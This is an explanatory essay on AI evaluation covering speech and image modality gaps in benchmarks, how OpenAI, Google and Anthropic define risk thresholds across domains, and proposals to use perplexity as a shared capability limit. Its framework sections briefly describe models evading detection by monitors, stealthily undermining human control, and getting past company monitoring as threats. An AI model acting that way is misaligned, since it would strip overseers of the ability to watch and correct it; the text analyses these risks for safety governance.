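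Speech scores have risen since the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems. At launch, the firm's *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* reported that GPT-4o scored 92% on the text version and much less in speech. A May 2026 post, listed by the news digest backlist, puts OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 at 96.6% on the spoken version. That is higher than GPT-4o's text score, but we would need GPT-Realtime-2's own text score to know whether it still has a gap between speech and text.

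Average gaps also hide many changes in individual answers that cancel out. *VākQA* (2026) gave a Gemini model factual questions in Telugu, an Indian language, both typed and spoken. Speech made 21.2% of the answers worse and 13.1% better, for a net loss of eight points. In one case, the model misheard a question about a state's official fruit and named a festival. But translating the typed questions into English also changed about a third of the answers, so some of the changes under speech may be ordinary instability that has little to do with sound.

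### Items that lose more than others

The simple equation assumes that a modality lowers performance by the same amount, c, on every problem. In educational testing, an item shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a mathematics question about cricket may be unexpectedly hard for children who have never seen the game. With AI models, the two groups can be the same model in two modalities, and an item shows differential functioning if changing the modality lowers performance on it much more or much less than on the others. The equation then needs a separate c for each item.

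GPT-5's average modality gap on SEAM depends partly on how many of the questions are about music. With images instead of text, the model scored 3.6 points higher in chess but 10.7 lower in graph theory, 15.2 lower in chemistry and 46.3 lower in music, an average loss of 17 points. The average loss would be 7 points without the music questions and 27 if they made up half the benchmark.

One type of question can account for most of the gap between text and speech. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested two small models on several kinds of reasoning problem. In one, called Web of Lies, several people accuse each other of lying and the model has to work out whether a particular person is telling the truth. Phi-4 solved 91.6% of these in text but did no better than chance in speech. Without the Web of Lies questions, its overall gap shrank from 13.1 points to 3.9, and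 the other model, Qwen, did 1.9 points *better* in speech than in text. These questions make up a quarter of Big Bench Audio (250 of 1,000), according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. A benchmark with fewer of them might have shown a much smaller gap.

Gaps from different benchmarks may not rank models the same way. Hua and colleagues compared their results with SEAM's for eight models that had taken both tests. The text scores correlated at 0.81 and the image scores at 0.91, but the gaps didn't correlate (−0.03). Part of the reason may be that weak models score near chance on SEAM even in text, so their scores can't fall much further with images. InternVL2.5-8B scored 32% there in text, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its gap was about zero. On Hua and colleagues' easier picture questions, its gap was 37 points. By contrast, when Hua and colleagues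 put their pictures into GSM8K problems, the gaps of nine models correlated at 0.98 with those on MMLU. Gaps seem to carry over to new questions only when the kind of picture stays the same.

### Failing to see and failing to reason

A model that fails a problem shown as an image may have misread the image, or it may have read it correctly and reasoned badly. One way to find out is to have the model copy the text out of the image and then solve the problem from its own copy. Sun and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, which had solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems as text and 30.7% as images. It solved 94.8% from its own copies, so it could read the images accurately.

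The model failed on images because it skipped the working and guessed at the result. Its answers averaged 617 characters when a problem came as text and 32 when it came as an image. When Sun and colleagues trained it on its own written solutions, paired with the images, its image score rose to 92.7%, so the low score had reflected a habit that was easy to change.

However, copying first lowered GPT-5.2's score on the same problems from 96.5% to 68.2%. The extra step can introduce errors, so a low score after copying doesn't prove that a model can't read.

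Hua and colleagues separated the stages differently, by replacing each picture with an image of the word it stood for. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.4% with ordinary words, 97.6% with images of words and 92.6% with pictures. Most of the drop therefore came from trouble recognising what the pictures showed, and very little from taking input as an image. Seven of the nine models they tested this way showed the same pattern.

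A cleaner method is to supply the correct observation. *AuDiR* (2026) does this for sounds, using four versions of each question:

1. The recording and the question.
2. The same, plus the rule needed to answer it.
3. The same again, plus a sentence stating what can be heard.
4. The rule and the question without the recording.

If the model fails the second version but passes the third, it probably misheard. If it also fails the third, it knows the rule and the facts but can't combine them. The fourth version identifies questions that a model can answer without listening.

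Whether to count a failure of perception depends on what we want to know. An engineer who wants a model to check circuit diagrams cares about the final answer, so errors in reading the diagram and errors in reasoning about the circuit both count. Someone asking whether the model understands circuits should use its score when it is given a correct description of the diagram.

### What "the same task" leaves out

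These comparisons assume that the two forms contain the same information, which is hard to arrange. Fu and colleagues first had GPT-4 describe the figures in their science questions. The descriptions often included reasoning and extra knowledge, which raised the text scores, so one of the researchers wrote them by hand instead. But a person who knows the question may still include the detail that answers it. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) therefore used scene descriptions written without access to the questions. Of the 500 descriptions, 110 later needed repairs, and the study reports the gap between the two forms separately for these and for the other 390.

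A description can also contain facts that the picture lacks. The text code for a chess position records whether each side may still castle, which the board doesn't show. Tang and colleagues say this affects very few of their questions. Pictures are more specific than words and often more ambiguous. Two people who matched the pictures in TokenSwap to one of four concepts got 92% and 89% right. With between four and five pictures per question, a person might misread at least one picture in a third of the questions. People might therefore share some of the models' loss, but nobody tested people on the full questions in both forms.

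Irrelevant details also change the scores. In tests by Sun and colleagues, changing only the font shifted accuracy by as much as 38 points, and handwriting lowered it the most. On real pages from scientific papers, GPT-5.2 answered 77.3% of questions correctly from page images but only 51.9% from the plain text, perhaps because developers train models on many such pages. In speech, playback speed can change the result. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) describes a model that got a spoken question wrong, then got it right when the researchers played the same recording 1.2 times faster.

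People also choose different words when they speak. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that casual spoken wording lengthened a typical prompt from 170 tokens to 210 and lowered accuracy even when the prompt was given as text. Tests that use typed questions read aloud miss this drop in accuracy, while tests that use natural speech combine it with any drop caused by processing audio. For computer use, where METR found very short time horizons, it isn't clear what a text version of the task would be, since finding the right button is part of the work.

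The two forms may also require different skills. A person can see from a graph that a curve is convex, but has to calculate to work this out from its formula. A model that succeeds equally often with both is equally capable of answering the question, though it may be using two unrelated abilities.

### From paper to screen

School testing had the same problem when exams moved to computers. Most countries switched the international PISA tests from paper to computer in 2015, so a fall in a country's score could have been caused by the new format rather than by worse schooling. Before the switch, the OECD, which runs PISA, randomly assigned students to paper or computer in a field trial. It couldn't give each student both versions, because students would remember the questions.

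The education researcher John Jerrim and colleagues later analysed the trial data from Germany, Ireland and Sweden. Students on computers scored up to about 20 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation, lower than students on paper. The OECD linked the new tests to the old ones using questions that were equally hard in both forms. For the remaining questions, it estimated a separate difficulty on the computer, rather than adding a fixed number of points to every score. This is the standard remedy for differential item functioning, and Jerrim and colleagues found that it reduced the effect of the switch but didn't remove it entirely.

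AI testers don't need to randomly assign test versions, as is done with students, because they can give each model both versions. The correction used for students' on-screen scores is harder to copy because it assumes that the screen makes a given question harder by about the same amount for students everywhere. GPT-5's score drops most on sheet music and Claude Opus 4.1's on drawings of networks, so each model would need its own set of corrections.

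## Do risk levels in company safety frameworks mean the same in every domain?

In AI companies' safety frameworks, a capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical in every domain. In November 2026 it gave its model GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating in both biology and AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A reader could easily conclude that the model was equally capable, or equally dangerous, in the two domains.

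### The thresholds of three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

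Anthropic originally organised its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. From 2024, a model that crossed certain thresholds had to meet the "ASL-3" standard for security or for protection against misuse. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and released version 3.3 in May (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). It now also publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models.

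| Company | Domain | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
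| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | High: has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tracked: creates a material risk of attacks that do significant harm. Critical: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
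| Google | Cybersecurity | Critical: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google | Harmful manipulation | Critical (exploratory): changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google | AI research and misalignment | Tracked: is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out its undermining human control. Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress, or, at a higher level, can automate any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |
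| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Includes a threshold for producing novel weapons, which version 3.3 revised |
| Anthropic | AI research | Compresses two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |

The companies don't track the same domains. Google has a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk didn't fit its criteria for severe harm.

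The thresholds for AI research also measure different things. OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps researchers, while Google's lower critical level depends on whether AI progress has already sped up. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its framework that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. Researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress, for example if they had to wait for scarce computing power. Anthropic uses a capability index to help judge whether the pace has doubled.

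### Three kinds of Tier 2

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has three numbered tiers. In biology and cybersecurity, Tier 2 is close to High and Tier 3 to Critical. There is also a set of tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The descriptions of Tier 2 use three different yardsticks:

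| Domain | What a Tier 2 model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets | What limits such organisations now |
| Biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Loss of control | Match the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks, and reliably evade detection | A human expert, and the methods for monitoring models |

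In cybersecurity, the tier depends largely on what the model can do by itself. In biology, it depends on how much a person gains from using the model, so the same model could reach Tier 2 for a novice but add little for an expert. For loss of control, OpenAI compares the model directly with a human expert.

The two comparisons may also diverge over time. The biology threshold is measured against tools from 2021, so it doesn't move when search engines or rival models improve. The cybersecurity threshold does move if "existing bottlenecks" means the ones that exist when OpenAI runs its tests, because a new model has fewer bottlenecks left to remove once attackers can automate their operations with other software. A model could then miss Tier 2 in cybersecurity even though an identical model would have qualified two years earlier.

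Tier 2 for loss of control also requires two abilities together, doing expert-level work and hiding from monitors. In cybersecurity, a model needs just one of the listed abilities. If a model has a 50% chance of having each of two unrelated abilities, it has a 75% chance of having at least one of them but only a 25% chance of having both.

OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and it hasn't set any tiers for harmful manipulation.

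### What could the shared label mean?

A shared label doesn't represent the same severity of harm in every domain, which limits how informative it is. The frameworks define severe harm once for all domains, but that definition only sets a minimum. OpenAI expects that a Critical model in biology could contribute to millions of deaths, far more than the minimum of thousands. The High level in self-improvement involves no direct harm. OpenAI chose it as an early sign that AI research may be speeding up, so that it can have stronger security in place before models reach the Critical level.

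A common minimum also requires an exchange rate between lives and money. OpenAI's governance framework sets the minimum at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, or $20 million per death. In the *Preparedness Framework*, a thousand deaths or grave injuries correspond to about $100 billion, or $100 million each. OpenAI doesn't present either figure as the value of a life. But cyberattacks mostly destroy money and biological attacks mostly kill people, so the choice between these rates could change their relative danger by a factor of five, and with it which domain looks more dangerous.

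Equal labels might instead mean equal risk, which combines severity with probability. Google defines its critical levels for misuse in this way, by the expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. A simple version of the calculation is

added expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success.

In this invented example, two models add the same expected harm:

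| | Attempts per year | Chance of success without and with the model | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 | 0.1% → 0.5% | 20,000 | 400 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,000 | 2% → 6% | 10 | 400 |

The biology model makes success five times as likely and the cyber model three times as likely, so equal risk doesn't mean that they help equally. If the police then learn to stop half of all biological plots before anyone uses a model, the biology figure falls to 200, although neither model has changed. Whether two models have equal expected harm therefore depends on the world they are in as well as on the models.

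Harm is still the most promising common measure, since a death counts the same whatever caused it, but it is hard to estimate. There have been enough cyberattacks to estimate success rates, but very few biological attacks, and a Critical biological threat would by definition have no precedent.

The remaining possibility is that equal labels call for equal safeguards. This was roughly how Anthropic's ASL-3 worked, since the term described a set of protections that several different thresholds could trigger. It is only partly true of OpenAI's levels. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, a High rating requires different measures in each domain:

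| Domain | Stronger security | Protection against misuse | Protection against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Before external release | – |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Before external release | Before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | – | – |

At the Critical level in any of the three domains, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

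Google recommends the same security level, "2+", for its critical levels in all three misuse domains, but for different reasons, so equal security levels don't imply equal danger. Google argues that the people a model would help most with biological or chemical weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. Hostile states might want a strong cyber model and be able to steal one, but defenders could use AI too, so higher security probably isn't justified. Manipulation does harm more slowly, which gives society time to respond.

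### When a company cannot rule a level out

Each company has to decide whether a particular model has reached a risk level. OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and has chosen a score on each that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could achieve, it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and gives it the best available tools. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The group then makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

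A low test score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but it isn't conclusive, since someone may later find better prompts or tools. A high score doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold either, because the tests are only stand-ins for the real ability. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because the company couldn't rule it out.

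This caution is sensible, but it makes the label depend on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. Suppose the threshold is 100 points in both cyber and biology, and a company applies the label whenever a model's true score could plausibly be that high. If its cyber tests are accurate to within 5 points and its biology tests only to within 25, it applies the label from a measured score of 95 in cyber but from 75 in biology. Two models with the same label could then be at very different distances from their thresholds, and better biology tests could remove the label from a model that hadn't changed.

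Anthropic has had a similar difficulty with its AI research threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, then called AI R&D-4, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

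### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and paused any internal work with it that didn't meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prescribes stopping all development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards, but OpenAI stopped only part of Astra's development. Some training and testing met the new rules and could continue, while a significant number of other tasks were still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also announced in the post that it would revise the framework.

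OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra had reached the level, but by 1 September it had concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the main evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that had been unknown until then.

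OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside testing firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold requires a model to succeed against "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "hardened". Its decision to rate Astra Critical is reasonable given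 the browser and operating system results, but a stricter reading of either word could have kept Astra at High.

The evidence was much weaker in biology, where OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution. Astra scored above the cut-off on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. It noted that laboratory studies with novices might still change the conclusion. Astra did not reach the cut-off on any of the four tests for the Critical level.

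Astra met the description of Critical in cybersecurity but not in biology. This doesn't establish that it was more capable in cybersecurity, because the two descriptions may not be equally demanding. Skilled teams of people already find unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. There is hardly any precedent for the first of the two routes to Critical in biology, which is enabling an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents. Critical in biology is probably the higher bar, measured by how few people could do the same. If OpenAI had set it lower, Astra might have been Critical in both domains with the same abilities.

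### Setting the pass mark

Exam boards have to turn a written description into a cut-off too. A nursing board might want to pass everyone who is just competent enough to practise safely, and then has to decide which score this corresponds to. Psychometricians call this standard setting. The best-known procedure is the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971:

1. A panel of experts agrees on what a borderline candidate is like, one who only just meets the description.
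2. For each question, every expert estimates the chance that a borderline candidate would answer correctly.
3. Each expert's estimates add up to the score that this expert would expect from a borderline candidate.
4. The average of these totals across the panel is the cut-off.

Here is an invented example with five questions and three experts:

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
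| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The average total is 3.0, so the cut-off is 60%. If the board replaces the fifth question with an easier one, for which the experts estimate 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the average rises to 3.5 and the cut-off to 70%. The cut-off rises because the test is easier, but a candidate still needs the same ability to pass. A company could use this method to keep its thresholds steady when it replaces old evaluations.

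Most of OpenAI's cut-offs for High in biology come from a different method. OpenAI gave the questions to human experts and usually set the cut-off at the score of an expert who does better than 80% of the others. OpenAI reports these results for Astra:

| Test | Cut-off | Human comparison | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
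| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge gained from hands-on experience | 80% | experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Using experts' scores requires no guessing and, like the Angoff method, allows for differences in difficulty. But with only 12 scientists, the cut-off depends on the scores of the best two or three. The comparison also doesn't measure what the threshold describes, because a model that troubleshoots better than most experts may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. The result can depend heavily on the scoring rules. In the third test, Astra was above the cut-off only because OpenAI counted its many refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model.

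For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used a method closer to Angoff's. It based three of the four cut-offs partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called the task difficult. The experts had to imagine a model that is barely Critical in biology because nobody has ever seen one, whereas examiners of nurses have met many who were barely competent. The experts also had no list of right and wrong answers to work through, because these tests score how well a model's predictions fit laboratory data.

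The four tests also each use a different measure of fit. Astra scored 0.53 on one test and 0.40 on another, both with a cut-off of 0.60, but this doesn't show that it was closer to Critical capability on the first than on the second.

Even perfect standard setting wouldn't make levels comparable across domains. Medical and legal licensing boards both pass people who are just competent enough to practise. It doesn't follow that a doctor who barely passes is as good at medicine as a lawyer who barely passes is at law. Both licences let the holder practise, but the boards never had to compare medicine with law.

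### "Similarly capable" models

Google's framework also lets the company consider what other publicly available models can do when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Google reasons that if other models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", releasing one more probably adds little risk.

The reasoning is sound within limits. If anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a model without safeguards, the safeguards on a second model prevent little harm. Comparing two models is also easier than comparing biology with cybersecurity, since both models can take the same tests. But the reasoning can fail in several ways.

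Google can test its own model without safeguards, but it usually has to test a rival's model with them, so a rival's model that often refuses would seem less capable than it is. On the test of hands-on knowledge, for example, Astra scored 63% as measured and 90% with refusals counted as correct. An outsider who saw only the first score might badly underestimate the model. This problem may be smaller than it first appears, because the clause is about models with few safeguards, and results would be more accurate for models that rarely refuse.

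Even within one domain, whether two models are "similarly capable" can depend on the test. The nonprofit SecureBio tested both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in biology. According to OpenAI's system card, they scored about the same on a test about human pathogens (65.9% for Astra and 66.5% for Sol), but Sol led on another test by 67.6% to 61.6%. An unrestricted version of Astra did better than Sol at rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of the published performance compared with Sol's 69%. Which of these results matters depends on what an attacker would need.

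Later models can have similarly uneven profiles. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology compared with earlier models rather than a clear improvement.

In its more detailed instructions, Google gives the example of another company's model that is at the same capability level and has weaker protections. But one level can cover a wide range of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models as High in both biology and cybersecurity: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Suppose a threshold is at 50 on some scale, a rival's model is at 55 and Google's new model is at 90. The new model could still add a great deal of risk. The test should therefore be whether the two models would help an attacker nearly equally, not whether they have the same label. Google would also have to apply its own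 definition to the rival's model, since a High rating from OpenAI isn't evidence that a model meets Google's description.

Small increases in risk can also add up across releases. Suppose companies accept any release that raises the chance of a successful attack by less than 0.5 percentage points compared with the models already available. If five companies released models one after another, and each raised the chance by 0.4 points, every release would pass but the chance would rise by two points in total. Comparing each model with a world without generative AI, as Google does when it defines its critical levels, would reveal the total increase.

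OpenAI has a similar clause with stricter conditions. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but it must first confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, and find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition prevents two companies from citing each other's models to justify removing safeguards altogether, although both could still become much laxer. Google's clause doesn't have this condition, but it treats rival models as only one consideration among several and leaves them out of the factors for judging safeguards on models that could accelerate AI research.

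### Do the domains need a common scale?

A company can run its framework without comparing domains. Whether a model needs better protection against biological misuse depends on what it can do in biology, not on its cybersecurity rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accordingly lists separate evaluations for High and Critical capability in biology, Critical capability in cybersecurity and High capability in self-improvement. A single scale could do harm if it encouraged people to average the domains, because a weak result in cybersecurity does not make a biological weapon less dangerous.

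Safeguards that apply to a whole model don't require a common scale of ability either. A company can't protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at one level for biology and another for AI research, but it can use the strictest level that any domain calls for. For example, Google recommends security level 2+ for a model that reaches its critical level in cybersecurity, and level 4 for one that reaches its highest critical level in AI research. If a model reached both, the recommendation would be level 4. This works because the security levels are in order, whether or not the two abilities are comparable.

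The first version of OpenAI's framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI removed because they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes the change as a loss, because the four levels had made it possible to place models on a scale of danger from 0.0 to 4.0 and to ask how dangerous a Medium model was. Intermediate levels can help a company anticipate a threshold, but decimals such as 2.5 treat an ordinal scale as an interval one, and nobody has shown that the steps between levels are equal, even within one domain.

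A better reason to want a common scale is that separate thresholds make it hard for outsiders to notice if a company is stricter in one domain than in another. A company might set a threshold that is harder to reach in programming-related fields, where safeguards annoy paying customers, than in biology, where they affect fewer people, and call both High. To show that the programming threshold was too lax, a critic would have to compare the risks that the company accepts in each domain.

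Risks can also combine across domains. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber capability and the ability to act on its own for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. Two models with the same biology rating could then pose different biological risks because one is better at hacking. Thresholds that consider each domain alone can miss this, and a common scale wouldn't capture it by itself either.

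The lack of a common scale matters most when companies set budgets. Safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that can afford only one major improvement this year has to decide whether it would prevent more harm in biology or in cybersecurity. Choosing the domain with the higher label could be a mistake, because a High model in biology might add more expected harm than a Critical one in cybersecurity. Even a rough estimate of expected deaths and losses, one that could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction, would be more useful here than the labels, as long as the ranges for the two domains didn't overlap completely.

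## Could AI companies use one capability number as a shared limit?

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. It suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared limit has to be about equally strict for every company, because a company with a looser version could pull ahead while keeping the agreement. The companies' numbers therefore have to be comparable, which isn't necessary for a threshold that applies only within one company's safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that the numbers aren't currently comparable.

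### From probabilities to perplexity

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. This average is the loss, and perplexity follows from it:

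loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, perplexity = e^loss.

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. If a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, the loss, is 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's test corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.47. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

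Loss and perplexity always rise and fall together, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, dated 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use for shared safety standards. He argues that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text. If so, better prediction should improve AI in many domains at once.

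He also had a practical reason. Benchmarks wear out quickly as models master them, whereas perplexity has remained a usable yardstick for years, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 on, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports. These are Pachocki's figures, with the perplexities added:

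| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which he can't specify |

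Pachocki says that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to old mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in AI research itself could come as soon as 2027. Companies would therefore agree not to go below a certain loss until they met a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as having a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. They would then move on to the next limit. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements.

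The table matches losses to abilities after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). To set a limit that stops short of a particular danger, a company has to know in advance where on the scale that danger lies.

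Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up. Perplexity is an awkward measure for such limits because it has no human reference point. People don't assign a probability to every possible next token, and nobody judges programmers by how well they guess the next fragment of someone else's code. To express such a limit as a loss, companies would first have to find out which losses correspond to which levels of skill in each domain.

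### Each company's own code

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was eager to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve. But Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so its numbers and OpenAI's are on different scales. Code full of standard phrases is easier to predict, so the same model would probably get different losses on the two companies' files.

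The way a model splits text into tokens also changes the result, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character program equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If the first model splits the program into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems in mathematics.

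Losses can be hard to compare even within one company. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's published figures may not be corrected for this. If the new method produces 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 in the old tokens. GPT-4o would then be a clear improvement on GPT-4, whose loss was 0.91, instead of almost level with it.

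Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan thinks people can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Even the shapes can mislead, because a company whose tokens are longer has larger losses and its yearly improvements look larger too, so a steeper curve doesn't prove faster progress. The ratio of two slopes on the same curve is safer to compare. If a company's loss fell twice as fast after some date as before it, that stays true whether tokens are long or short. A different test text could still change the ratio, for example if it contained few passages hard enough for better models to improve on.

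### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's other objections would apply even if every company used the same text and tokens. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and companies can change it by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

To show how much loss leaves out, Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

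| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

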